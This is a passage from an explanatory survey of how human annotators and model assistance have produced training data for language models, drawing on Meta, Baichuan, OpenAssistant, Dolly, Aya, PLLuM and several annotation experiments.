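6. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained model on the kept responses, along with other synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data. It then trains the result on recent preference pairs, and the improved models answer requests in the next round.

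In the deposit case, an annotator might correct the claim that the landlord has fourteen days to reply. The corrected email would go into the reward model's training data as the best of three emails. In SFT, Llama 3 would usually learn to reproduce a different email, written by a model and picked by the reward model.

Rejection sampling works because a model's best answer can be much better than its typical one. If each sample has an independent probability p of being excellent, the probability that at least one of K samples is excellent is

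1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.1, this is 65% for 10 samples and 96% for 30. But the samples aren't independent, since a model that makes a mistake about tenancy law in one email will tend to repeat it in all thirty. The reward model must also pick out the excellent response. Meta checked quality with both its reward model and a Llama model acting as judge. The two often disagreed, and Meta caught the most good examples by keeping any that either one rated highly.

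Filtering can also do harm. For code, Meta at first kept only responses that a model judge gave full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell because the filter had mostly removed the difficult requests. Meta then had the responses to some of the hardest requests revised until they passed. A high rejection rate can therefore mean more than paying for replacements, since the remaining examples may be the easy ones.

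Meta concentrated human work in areas where its models were weak. It asked people for mathematics questions that targeted skills the model lacked. Linguists and native speakers wrote data in languages other than English, although their data made up only 2.4% of the multilingual SFT mix. For tool use, such as calling a search engine, annotators compared two candidate messages at each step and edited one if both had serious problems. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have less to correct. It used almost no human annotation for very long documents, because reading them was too slow and tedious.

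Model-written answers had limits too. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own coding answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the code, returned the error messages to the model, and kept only solutions that passed the checks. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Running the code gave the model information it didn't have, as an annotator who knows tenancy law would for the email.

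### Baichuan, 2024: when annotators should rewrite

*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese company Baichuan sampled several responses to each prompt from models of different sizes. Software sent the responses to annotators who specialised in that type of task, and the annotators ranked them. If even the best response fell short of the standard, the annotator had to rewrite it.

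Several drafts are more likely to include a usable one, but they take longer to read. Take the email from the previous section, which takes 20 minutes to write, 3 minutes to check as a draft, and 5 minutes to edit. Suppose only 30% of drafts are usable:

| Arrangement | Chance of a usable draft | Average time per email |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | – | 20 min |
| One draft | 30% | 18.5 min |
| Five drafts, annotator reads all | 83% | 22.5 min |
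| Five drafts, a perfect filter picks one | 83% | 10.5 min |

With these invented numbers, giving an annotator five drafts is worse than giving none, unless something other than the annotator sorts them. Baichuan uses a reward model or an LLM judge to screen responses before people see them, partly to get sets of responses that clearly differ in quality, so that the rankings carry more information. When collecting preference data, it removes prompts whose responses all score highly or about the same, so people spend no time on requests the model already handles well.

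Annotators also mark factual and logical errors and explain each one in a note, which makes their work useful for more than ranking answers. Lin and colleagues found the LLM judge good enough to replace annotators for some mathematics and reasoning problems with known answers.

Models help with the rewriting as well. An annotator may see a model's critique of a response before editing the response. Alternatively, people read a sample of the data and list its typical defects, and a model then looks for those defects in the rest of the data and rewrites the affected responses. If the sample contains ten emails that invent legal deadlines, listing that defect once could lead to corrections in thousands of other emails. Lin and colleagues report that critiques make editing faster and better, but they don't say by how much.

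For tasks that need expertise or creativity, they consider it unrealistic and uneconomic to expect annotators to write good answers every time, so they use instruction back-translation, which starts from the response. A quality model selects good public texts, such as advertising copy, model essays and popular posts. For each one, a language model writes a request that the text would answer. For example, a well-argued published letter from a tenant could become the response to "Write a letter disputing a deduction from my deposit."

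The response is then written by a person, but one who was not an annotator and had no such request in mind. Developers pay for selection instead of expert writing. But people publish essays and advertisements much more often than routine emails to landlords, so the method covers some kinds of request far better than others.

### What people still do in the reports of 2025 and 2026

In some recent pipelines the "annotator" is a model, so "annotated" in a current report doesn't always mean that a person did the work. *Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (2025) calls gpt-oss-120b its annotator. The developers chose this openly available OpenAI model for its computing efficiency. The dataset has millions of instruction-response pairs with written-out reasoning. The developers use rules to remove duplicates and low-quality samples, check correctness with an LLM judge, and execute the answers where possible.

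New datasets also reuse human text. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025, listed the sources of their fine-tuning data, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which trains its own models on that data, reproduces the list. Of about 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples, 7,132 (about 0.3%) come from OpenAssistant, the crowd-written dataset. Another 302,406 (14%) come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, so people wrote the requests and ChatGPT wrote the original replies. Three synthetic mathematics sets together supply about 220,000 examples.

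In this mixture, people's main visible contribution is the questions, which they asked for their own purposes, not as paid annotators. Model-written instruction data also enters training earlier than it used to. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes 1.1 billion tokens of instruction data labelled synthetic in "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. That is only about 1% of the stage's 100 billion tokens, but the model has already trained on many example answers before fine-tuning begins.

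Reusing datasets can make it impossible to calculate how much of the training data is human work. *Motif 3* (2026) takes most of its SFT data from selected datasets in Nvidia's Nemotron family and adds collected and synthetic examples. Any human work in the Nemotron data is therefore included, but Motif's developers did not commission it or pay for it directly. For tasks with many steps, they use a preliminary model to find the decisions where failed attempts tend to go wrong, and obtain corrected actions for similar cases. In 2022, annotators would have been a natural choice for finding a model's typical mistakes.

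Language is another reason to keep work in-house. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers took most of their English instruction data from open repositories but built all the Korean data themselves. The report calls high-quality Korean reasoning data scarce and gives the method as "data curation and augmentation", which could mean anything from native speakers writing answers to a program translating English ones.

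The volunteers who labelled data for Apertus, an open Swiss model, had a narrower task. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the project filtered its instruction data for licensing problems, leaked test questions and ideologically sensitive content. Volunteers labelled a representative subset, and the developers used these labels to evaluate and calibrate candidate classifiers, then ran one classifier on the full dataset. A volunteer's label, including a mistaken one, could therefore affect decisions about a huge number of examples, which makes agreement between volunteers and sample size more important than when each label affects only one example.

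People still rank responses on a large scale. For *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), annotators ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from public preference datasets with two existing responses per prompt, and a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the third.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone further in replacing those judgments. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), developers have usually relied on extensive human annotation to train reward models for tasks without checkable answers. DeepSeek dropped these reward models. It prepared training data with rubrics and used the model being trained as the judge, with reinforcement learning improving both its answers and its judging. The company reports better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

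"Minimal" could mean a few hundred judgments or tens of thousands. If the model's judging depends on them, each one matters more than a single comparison did for Llama 2. A rubric has just as much influence, because a line such as "does not invent legal deadlines" applies to every email the model writes in training, whether a person or a model wrote the line.

### What companies don't disclose

Companies have disclosed less about the people involved as their pipelines have grown more complicated. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined three years of public documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He asked ten questions of each, including how the company chose and prepared annotators, where the prompts came from, and whether it filtered the results. The documentation was mostly clear about the format of the annotation task, but had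 much less detail on how companies selected and trained annotators, how annotators' backgrounds might influence the data, or how developers chose prompts and filtered answers. Recent reports often omit how the company collected human feedback.

Chalkidis worries that this hides people's labour. It also makes the apparent decline in human work hard to measure. If a report mentions no annotators, the company may have used none, or it may prefer not to discuss them. Data gives companies a competitive edge, so they have a reason not to disclose the parts that work best. His audit concentrates on preference data, but the same incentive applies to written answers.

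The companies also don't report what the annotation cost. Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting InstructGPT's data and training on it cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost. They report that training used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for the largest SFT model, against 3,640 for GPT-3, but give no figure for the contractors' hours or pay. Meta gives the number of written answers and comparisons but not what either cost. Without prices and rejection rates, nobody outside Meta can work out the cost per accepted example, or tell whether the company stopped at 27,540 answers because more would not have helped or because comparisons were better value.

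Developers also choose which experiments to report. A developer who tried three ways of using annotators and kept one has little reason to write up the other two, and a successful model doesn't show that each step in its pipeline was necessary. Llama 3 improved over six rounds in which the prompts, the reward model, the filters and the chat model all changed. To learn what the annotators' edits contributed, Meta would have had to train a second model on the same requests without the edits.

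## Records from open projects: volunteers, employees and language communities

OpenAI and Meta paid their annotators and kept most of the data private. Some open projects collected instruction data from volunteers, or from employees who received only their usual salary, and published their methods. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers from around the world, Dolly on the staff of one company, and Aya on people who wanted AI to work in their own languages. The Polish project PLLuM paid its annotators but also published its rules for training and reviewing them, which makes it a useful comparison.

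### OpenAssistant, 2023: conversations in small pieces

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks on a website. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, or about 2.9 per message. Volunteers averaged about 46 tasks each, but a small number of them did a large share of the work.

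Because volunteers can leave at any moment, the site offered single steps rather than whole conversations to write. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant or as the user, label a message, or rank competing replies. Whatever they finished before leaving was still usable. Volunteers could pick a type of task or let the site assign one based on what was most needed.

The site assembled these pieces into conversation trees. Each tree starts from one opening prompt and branches wherever several people reply to the same message. Any path from the start is a conversation. If the opening prompt asked for the deposit email, two volunteers might each write a version. Another might then ask for the first version to be firmer, and someone else might ask for the second to mention photographs of the counter.

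Kilcher and colleagues list settings with a target of nine messages per tree, at most two assistant replies to a prompt and one follow-up to each reply. One tree allowed by these settings has an opening prompt, two replies, a follow-up to each, and two replies to each follow-up (1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9). Each message needs three reviews, and each competing pair of replies needs three rankings. The tree's six assistant replies therefore require 9 writing tasks, 27 reviews and 9 rankings, so 36 of the 45 tasks review or rank messages rather than write them. The settings changed during the project.

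Software moved each tree through a series of states:

- Initial prompt review: several volunteers judged the opening prompt, since a bad one would waste all the work that followed. If they found it to be spam or unsuitable, the software aborted the tree.
- Growing: the site handed out tasks for replies, labels and rankings.
- End: the tree had reached its target size or met another stopping rule.

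Moderators could halt a tree at any point, and the software halted one automatically if more than 25 people skipped the same message. This was an easy way to find requests that nobody could answer or wanted to answer.

### Many prompts, few answers

Writing opening prompts was so popular that the project held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 conversation trees in the dataset (16.5%) are complete, mostly because 52,159 (78%) are single prompts still waiting in the lottery. Of the other 14,338 trees, 76% are complete.

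Opening prompts make up 41% of all messages, although a nine-message tree contains only one. Turning every waiting prompt into a full tree would have required about 417,000 more messages, over two and a half times as many as the whole project collected.

Many volunteers told the organisers that replying as the assistant was the most enjoyable task, because the topics were so varied. But a good reply can take research and careful writing, while a prompt takes one idea and perhaps a minute, and volunteers did more of the quicker task. The backlog therefore doesn't show that they disliked answering. The site's limits also affected the size of the backlog. Under the final settings, the site stopped accepting prompts in a language once 1,000 were waiting. That would allow at most 35,000 across 35 languages, so the limit must have been looser, or absent, for part of the project.

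Volunteers can therefore supply far more requests than they can answer. This is a reason for developers to have people write the instructions and a model write the responses, provided the model's answers are good enough.

### Points, moderators and merged rankings

The site awarded points and ranked volunteers on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. An assistant reply earned more points than an opening prompt because it took more effort. Much of the credit came later, as a reply gained points if other volunteers ranked it highly and lost them if they marked it as spam or voted it down. Someone who submitted nonsense to climb the leaderboard would therefore gain little. However, these points depended on other volunteers' approval, so a reply with a confident mistake about tenancy law could still score well if none of them looked it up.

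There were too few moderators to read everything, so they had their own leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Moderators used it to decide whose messages to read first, and they could delete everything a user had written. Kilcher and colleagues call the Trollboard effective but give no figures.

Kilcher and colleagues report that the project deleted 3,422 of the 74,781 messages in one sample, or 4.6%. An automatic detector rated the deleted messages as more toxic than the rest, but their average scores were still low. They suggest that volunteers and moderators also removed messages for factual errors or poor grammar, which a toxicity filter would have missed.

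The project combined volunteers' rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people prefer each one. It then accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose seven volunteers rank three replies. Three choose the order A, B, C; two choose B, C, A; and two choose C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so the preferences form a circle. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results and skips the third, which gives the order A, B, C. With only two replies per prompt, as in the published settings, no circle can arise and the method amounts to a majority vote.

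These rankings worked well for picking out good conversations but perhaps less well for reinforcement learning, which improved the OpenAssistant models less uniformly than it had improved InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because the volunteers had ranked replies written by other people, whereas OpenAI's contractors ranked the model's own replies.

### How human the OpenAssistant data is

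ChatGPT was already popular when the project began, so volunteers could paste in its answers, although the guidelines forbade this. The organisers banned people they caught, deleted their contributions, and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Volunteers could still avoid detection by deleting those phrases. Kilcher and colleagues count 8,576 messages (5.3%) as synthetic and acknowledge that some other ChatGPT text may remain, so the other 152,867 messages are an upper limit on the number written by people.

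The volunteers were not representative of future users. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. About 62% found the tasks enjoyable, 41% found them repetitive, and 96% were glad to have taken part. But these respondents were only 2% of the volunteers, and the organisers had recruited them through the project's chat server, where volunteers who lost interest early were unlikely to see the invitation.

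Fine-tuning on the top-ranked conversations raised the 40-billion-parameter model Falcon from 72.3 to 74.0 on a set of standard language tests, but left the smaller Pythia at 60.3. Neither experiment compared the volunteers' answers with model-written answers to the same prompts.

### Dolly, 2023: employees as writers

The software company Databricks wanted a chat model that its customers could use commercially. It had trained its first version of Dolly on ChatGPT's output, but OpenAI's terms forbid using that output to build competing models, so Databricks asked its roughly 5,000 employees to write new examples. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi described a "gamified" process that encouraged people to submit examples and improve their colleagues'. Employees wrote about 15,000 instruction-response pairs.

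Databricks employees wrote examples in eight categories, including brainstorming, summarisation and a free-form category. The company told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia. Halfway through, it also let them answer colleagues' questions, if they rephrased the question and could reasonably expect to answer it correctly. Employees therefore didn't have to invent both the question and the answer for every example, and at least some questions were answered by someone who knew the subject.

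Databricks kept its guidelines short "so as to encourage a high task completion rate", and warned that this might have made people less rigorous in following them. In terms of the earlier cost formula, it accepted a lower share of good examples in return for cheaper writing. The warning was justified. According to the company's *dolly-v2-12b* documentation, the data may contain typos and factual errors and may reflect Wikipedia's biases. A proposed correction in the dataset's Databricks repository would also remove entries whose response only repeats the instruction, which a few lines of code could have found before release.

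A later clean-up, *databricks-dolly-15k-cleanset*, used the commercial tool Cleanlab Studio and found many poor responses and vague or incomplete prompts. This is a vendor's assessment and doesn't give an error rate. Still, uneven quality is one possible reason why a model trained on 3,000 chosen Dolly examples beat one trained on all 13,500 in the experiment by Arabelly and colleagues.

Ghodsi acknowledged that the writers were mostly male employees of a technology company, with few doctors or musicians among them. Proofreading the examples would not correct that imbalance. Databricks paid no separate fee for the writers' time, but it still paid their salaries. If each example took ten minutes (an assumption, since the company gives no figure), 15,000 examples would take 2,500 hours of salaried work.

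### Aya, 2024: writing and editing in 65 languages

Nearly all instruction datasets were in English when Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere, started the Aya project. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, report that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered over a year. The resulting dataset has 204,114 instruction-response pairs in 65 languages.

Contributors could write a new pair, edit an existing one, or rate other people's work. They wrote 138,844 pairs (68%) from scratch. Another 43,641 are edits of other contributors' pairs, and 21,629 are edits of examples from existing datasets, some of them machine-translated.

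The organisers loaded about a million machine-translated pairs for people to improve, but the dataset includes only 7,757 edited translations. An edit could earn three points and a new pair only two, so the scoring didn't discourage editing. Volunteers may have preferred writing about their own culture to repairing translated English. The counts alone don't show whether they did, because the dataset leaves out edits that changed fewer than five characters, and Singh and colleagues don't say how long either task took.

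Editing made responses 25% longer on average, and 40% longer when the original came from another Aya contributor. The dataset keeps both the original and edited pairs, so an improved example can appear twice, once with its faults. Anyone training on the data may want to drop the earlier version.

Aya had no professional reviewers for 65 languages, so contributors reviewed each other's work. Other speakers of the same language edited new pairs, and the edited versions then received another round of feedback. Halfway through the project, the organisers added the Aya Score to the leaderboard, showing the average rating that peers had given each contributor's examples. Contributions then increased and responses became longer.

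The organisers' guidelines asked people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, which suits a model trained on little text in a language. But length is a weak guide to quality. Its correlation with a pair's approval rate was 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in approval. There was also no comparison group without the score, so other changes during the year may have contributed to the rise.

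Contributors approved about 81% of the new Aya pairs they rated, against 50% for xP3, an older multilingual collection made by inserting existing language-processing data into templates. This is the project's most direct evidence of quality, and it suggests that fluent speakers found people's own writing better than templated text. But the raters were members of the project and had the same guidelines as the writers. If they preferred fuller answers, they would have favoured Aya's pairs even where xP3's short answers were correct.

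Peer review also failed sometimes. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, often using a passage of text as the "instruction" and its continuation as the response. Adding a request such as "Complete this extract" would have made these pairs valid examples. A reviewer who checked the first twenty contributions would probably have spotted the misunderstanding.

Some languages had almost nobody to review other volunteers' work. One volunteer wrote and edited everything in Sindhi, and another did so in Zulu. In 12 languages, no more than five people supplied all the examples. A model trained on such data may learn one person's writing habits as if they were general features of the language.

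### PLLuM, 2025: a small trained staff

The developers of PLLuM, a family of Polish language models funded by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, hired annotators as employees. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were over 50, most with degrees in linguistics or other humanities, and that computer science graduates handled technical instructions.

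New annotators trained for four weeks. The team met weekly to discuss difficult cases, and the guidelines changed as the work went on. A "super-annotator", an experienced colleague with a doctorate, reviewed all the instructions and gave the writers feedback.

The project rejected agreement scores because they don't suit emails or conversations. It also didn't report how often reviewers sent work back, so outsiders can see that the procedure was thorough but can't tell how well it worked.

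The training set has 77,574 instructions from three kinds of source:

| Source | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Organic": written or adapted by annotators | 38,106 | 49% |
| "Converted": existing language datasets put into question-and-answer form | 33,789 | 44% |
| Synthetic: generated by other models | 5,679 | 7% |

The "organic" data includes some text that people didn't write. Annotators adapted some examples from English datasets, many of which were simplistic or wrong. They also collected over 3,500 conversations, some by chatting with early PLLuM models and correcting the replies. Converted examples were cheap to produce but repetitive, so the team normally took no more than 1,000 from any one source.

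Pęzik and colleagues didn't run a controlled comparison of human-written and synthetic data, and their closest evidence concerns emails. In Polish, the first line after a greeting and a comma starts with a lowercase letter, and no comma follows the closing phrase. Early PLLuM models followed such rules inconsistently, but fewer than 100 carefully written email examples were enough to teach the models these rules. A GPT-4-style email broke both rules and opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you well", which sounds odd in Polish.

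The problem partly returned when PLLuM began training on preferences. Annotators chose between responses from various models, most of them trained mainly on English, and the responses they preferred sometimes used English punctuation. An annotator can choose the more helpful of two emails without noticing that both contain a comma error. Preference training thus undid part of what the model had learned from answers written by people.

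On 600 questions about Polish language and culture, three of the four models fine-tuned on the corpus scored below their makers' own chat versions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 38.7 after fine-tuning on the corpus, compared with 47.8 for Meta's chat version. Its score rose to 65.2 when the team continued pretraining on about 150 billion tokens, largely of Polish text, before fine-tuning. The carefully written examples taught the model how to write an email, but it gained most of its knowledge of Poland from pretraining.

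### What took the place of piecework pay

Each project gave people a different reason to take part, and each had different faults in its data:

| Project | Why people took part | What the checks caught | What they missed or could not fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Enjoyment, points, a public cause | Spam, trolling, obvious ChatGPT text | Disguised ChatGPT text, dominance of power users |
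| Dolly | An employer's request and a game | Not reported | Repeated instructions, vague prompts, a narrow group of writers |
| Aya | Attachment to a language, recognition | Short or clumsy answers | Thousands of badly framed examples, languages with one writer |
| PLLuM | Employment | Errors in adapted English data | Unknown, as no rejection rate is available |

Votes from many people help filter out spam but, as the earlier calculations showed, do little to correct a mistake that most voters share. Training can prevent such mistakes, but it is only useful if people stay long enough to apply it. Aya's contributors were active for five days on average, so most would have left before finishing four weeks of training.

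None of the projects had paid and unpaid people do the same task, so their records can't show whether volunteers write better or worse than contractors. The records also don't give the hours worked, and the projects had costs for software, moderators and organisers. Even the volunteer projects included some paid work. Aya, for example, hired professionals to correct the translated prompts in part of its test set.

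Unpaid contributors also decide what a dataset is about. Aya's Telugu organiser made sure to include as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as the volunteers could find. More than one contributor wrote examples with their grandparents. Few people care as much about routine writing such as a letter to a landlord, and PLLuM employed people to write its correctly punctuated emails.

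## Experiments on annotators who work with model suggestions

Experiments can give a model's help to only some annotators and so measure how much time it saves, which the records of company and open projects don't show. In experiments since 2021, annotators with this help have taken anywhere from less than half the usual time to two thirds more than usual. Some experiments also measure anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

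A model can assist an annotator at three points. Before the annotator starts, it can supply a draft or a suggested label, which is called pre-annotation. During the work, it can help on request, for instance by writing a version of the deposit email when the annotator presses a button. Afterwards, it can judge the result and return comments. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that does all three and reports a separate study of each.

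### MILO: a draft, an assistant and a judge

In the first study, professional annotators judged whether each comment on social media posts was relevant and civil, and whether it had any of six features such as humour or emotional support. A small Llama model, fine-tuned on earlier labels, pre-selected the answers and displayed its confidence. Wang and colleagues split 46 annotators into two groups and gave both the same 1,187 comments. Pre-selection saved an average of 3.2 seconds per comment (12%; 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.7 seconds). Accuracy, measured against auditors' labels, was 96.3% without pre-selection and 96.5% with it.

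These averages understate the changes, because most of the features are rare and the right answer is usually no. Annotators with help found 67% of the comments that asked a meaningful question, compared with 46% without help. But only 40% of the comments they marked as informative were informative, compared with 62.5% without help.

Annotators also took longer when they disagreed with the model. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that professionals think critically about suggestions, but ambiguous comments would also cause both disagreement and slow work.

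The second study is closer to instruction data because its annotators wrote answers. Two groups of ten people answered the same questions about 714 images. One group had a button that produced an answer from a version of Llama 3. They could use this answer as a starting point, but they had to write their own in a separate box and were told not to paste.

The group with the button took 23% longer, although the paper's abstract credits MILO with reducing handling time. Their answers were also 39% longer (53 words compared with 38). Auditors then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which group had written which. They judged the assisted answer more helpful in 26% of pairs and less helpful in 23%, and called the rest ties. That is a difference of about 22 answers out of 714, which could easily be chance. The results varied widely by type of question:

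| Type of question | Time alone | Time with assistant | Unassisted answer more accurate | Assisted answer more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 389 s | 444 s | 13.6% | 17.4% |
| Creative writing | 484 s | 335 s | 0% | 5.0% |
| Text in the image | 156 s | 289 s | 13.3% | 31.1% |
| Recognising objects | 213 s | 443 s | 30.4% | 6.5% |
| Understanding a scene | 244 s | 551 s | 46.7% | 13.3% |
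| Suggestions | 268 s | 490 s | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| All | 354 s | 436 s | 15.6% | 15.9% |

The assistant saved time only on creative requests, which took longest to answer unaided. For the other types, annotators often had to read three to five paragraphs and check them against the image to write a few sentences. In terms of the earlier break-even formula, checking took a long time, and annotators still did most of the writing because they were not allowed to paste.

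The accuracy results for objects and scenes are more worrying. Annotators included some of the model's invented details in their answers, although the guidelines told them to use its text only as a starting point. Every question type except knowledge had fewer than 50 questions, so the percentages are rough. The annotators were also new to the tool and might have become faster with practice. They reported the tool made the work less tiring.

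In the third study, Llama 3 70B graded 397 written answers on comprehensiveness, grammar, instruction-following and tone. Seventeen researchers reviewed its grades and agreed with all four grades on 79.6% of the answers. But most answers got top grades from both the model and the researchers, so much of this agreement could be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report kappa. The researchers also saw the model's grades before giving their own, so anchoring may have raised the agreement rate. The study didn't test whether annotators wrote better answers after reading the model's comments.

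### Correcting a conversation turn by turn

A mistake in a draft takes more work to fix when later text depends on it. Suppose a model drafts a six-turn conversation between a tenant and an adviser, and in the second turn the adviser invents a fourteen-day deadline. The tenant will probably ask about the deadline next, and the adviser will explain it. An annotator who receives the finished conversation has to rewrite most of it. If the annotator corrects the second turn before the model writes the third, only that turn needs fixing.

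In a simple model, each turn introduces a new mistake with probability q, and a mistake spoils every later turn unless someone corrects it at once. If the annotator corrects only the finished draft, turn i needs rewriting with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁱ. With q = 0.2 and six turns, the annotator rewrites about 3.0 turns on average, compared with 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 when correcting each turn as it is generated. Real mistakes don't always spread, so the difference should be smaller in practice.

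Menini, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *First-AID*, built an annotation interface that allows this kind of early correction. Annotators can write a dialogue by hand, edit a finished draft, or build the dialogue turn by turn. In the last mode, the model offers several versions of the next turn, and the annotator picks and edits one (or writes a new one) before the model continues. Fifty fact-checkers and members of organisations that counter hate speech tried each mode for about 20 minutes, writing dialogues based on fact-checking articles:

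| | By hand | Editing a finished draft | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per dialogue | 1,006 s | 825 s | 479 s |
| Turns per dialogue | 4.7 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Time per turn | 212 s | 132 s | 120 s |
| Words per minute | 7.9 | 11.8 | 17.7 |

Working turn by turn took 42% less time per dialogue than editing a finished draft, but only 9% less time per turn, so most of the saving came from shorter dialogues. Words per minute rose by half because the turns were longer, but an annotator can raise that figure just by accepting a wordy suggestion.

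Menini and colleagues did not have anyone rate the quality of the finished dialogues, so some of the speed may come from less careful checking. Participants gave a different reason to prefer turn-by-turn work, saying that it let them control where the conversation went, while finished drafts could be repetitive.

### Suggestions for questions and answers

An experiment from before ChatGPT shows that results depend heavily on which suggestions annotators see. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write questions that a given Wikipedia passage could answer. A "generative annotation assistant" offered a question, which the worker could accept, edit or reject. The researchers compared twenty versions of the task and collected 2,000 validated examples from each.

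Workers without help took a median of 57 seconds per question. The median fell by 34%, to 37.5 seconds, when the assistant suggested the questions it rated most probable. It rose to 63 seconds when the assistant suggested questions on which a separate question-answering model had low confidence, probably because those suggestions were stranger and needed more editing.

In other versions, workers earned a bonus for valid questions that the question-answering model got wrong. Without help, their median time was 61.5 seconds, and 1.9% of their questions fooled the model. One assistant, trained on difficult questions, suggested both a question and its answer. With its help, workers took 38.5 seconds, and 5.6% of their questions fooled the model.

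Bartolo and colleagues then trained a new model on each set of 2,000 examples. On one set of hard questions, the model trained on questions written with that assistant scored 40.3, compared with 34.2 for the model trained on questions from workers who had the bonus but no help. On an ordinary test, it scored slightly lower, at 83.8 compared with 85.0. Suggestions can therefore both save time and produce data that improves results on some tests, though not on all.

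Annotators had even less to write for *WANLI*, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) picked difficult examples from MultiNLI, a large human-written dataset, and had GPT-3 write new sentence pairs with the same pattern. A filter kept the half most likely to be hard for a model. Two crowdworkers then labelled each remaining pair and could revise or discard it.

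The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, of which only 3.5% contain a revision. Workers may have been dissatisfied with more pairs than this, because Liu and colleagues asked for minimal changes and kept a revision only when both workers had made one. In pilots, workers who revised more freely often brought back the repetitive patterns found in human-written datasets.

A model trained on WANLI beat one trained on MultiNLI, which is nearly four times larger, on all eight out-of-domain tests. The gain was 11 points on HANS, which tests whether models are misled by overlapping words, and 9 points on Adversarial NLI, for which crowdworkers wrote examples meant to defeat existing models. But the two datasets differ in several ways, including WANLI's focus on difficult examples and its filter, and Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to test each part separately. The human labels mattered because GPT-3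 often failed to reproduce the intended relationship. The starting examples were balanced across the three labels, but annotators marked only 15% of the generated pairs as contradictions.

*AIANO* (Khattab, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotation tool of the same name. Annotators search a set of documents, highlight the passages that answer a question, and only then ask a Llama model to draft the answer. Fifteen participants each did four questions with AIANO and four with Label Studio, a standard annotation tool. With AIANO, the median time was 6 minutes rather than 10, and participants found 88% of the relevant documents rather than 78%.

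Label Studio, however, had neither an AI assistant nor full-text search, so the experiment can't show how much the model contributed. The better coverage of documents was probably due more to the search than to the model. Khattab and colleagues did not assess the quality of the answers.

### How suggestions change judgments

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested anchoring directly in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance. The 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations. Most workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, as a list labelled as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1. In each group, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts.

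Suggestions slowed annotators down, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that they would save time. Annotators took 54.3 seconds per item without suggestions, 66.2 with highlighted answers, between 78 and 79 with GPT-4's lists, and 91.1 with Llama's list. On a second set of conversations, from Boston, a GPT-4 list raised the time from 72.2 to 84.4 seconds.

Part of the increase may come from an extra question that only the assisted annotators answered, about how helpful and accurate the suggestions were. Answering one short question could account for most of the 12 seconds added with highlighted answers, but probably not the 37 seconds added with Llama's list.

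On the New York excerpts, annotators with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task and the community better. They did no better or worse on test questions with clear answers, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

GPT-4's suggestions changed the annotators' labels a great deal. The labels chosen by at least three of five annotators had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the format. For labels that all five chose, the overlap rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing vaccination decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which would change the conclusions of a study of why people got vaccinated.

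The effect also makes models look better than they are. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the unaided labels and 0.79 when scored against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. F1 combines how many of the right labels a model finds and how many of its labels are right.

It isn't clear that the assisted labels are worse. The task is subjective, unaided annotators agreed only poorly to moderately, and some may have accepted a suggested theme that they had overlooked. But the judgments of annotators who have seen the same suggestion are far from independent, so their agreement overstates how reliable the labels are. The harm is easier to see when a suggestion is clearly wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which incorrect model labels made annotators less accurate.

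### Experts who correct most of the draft

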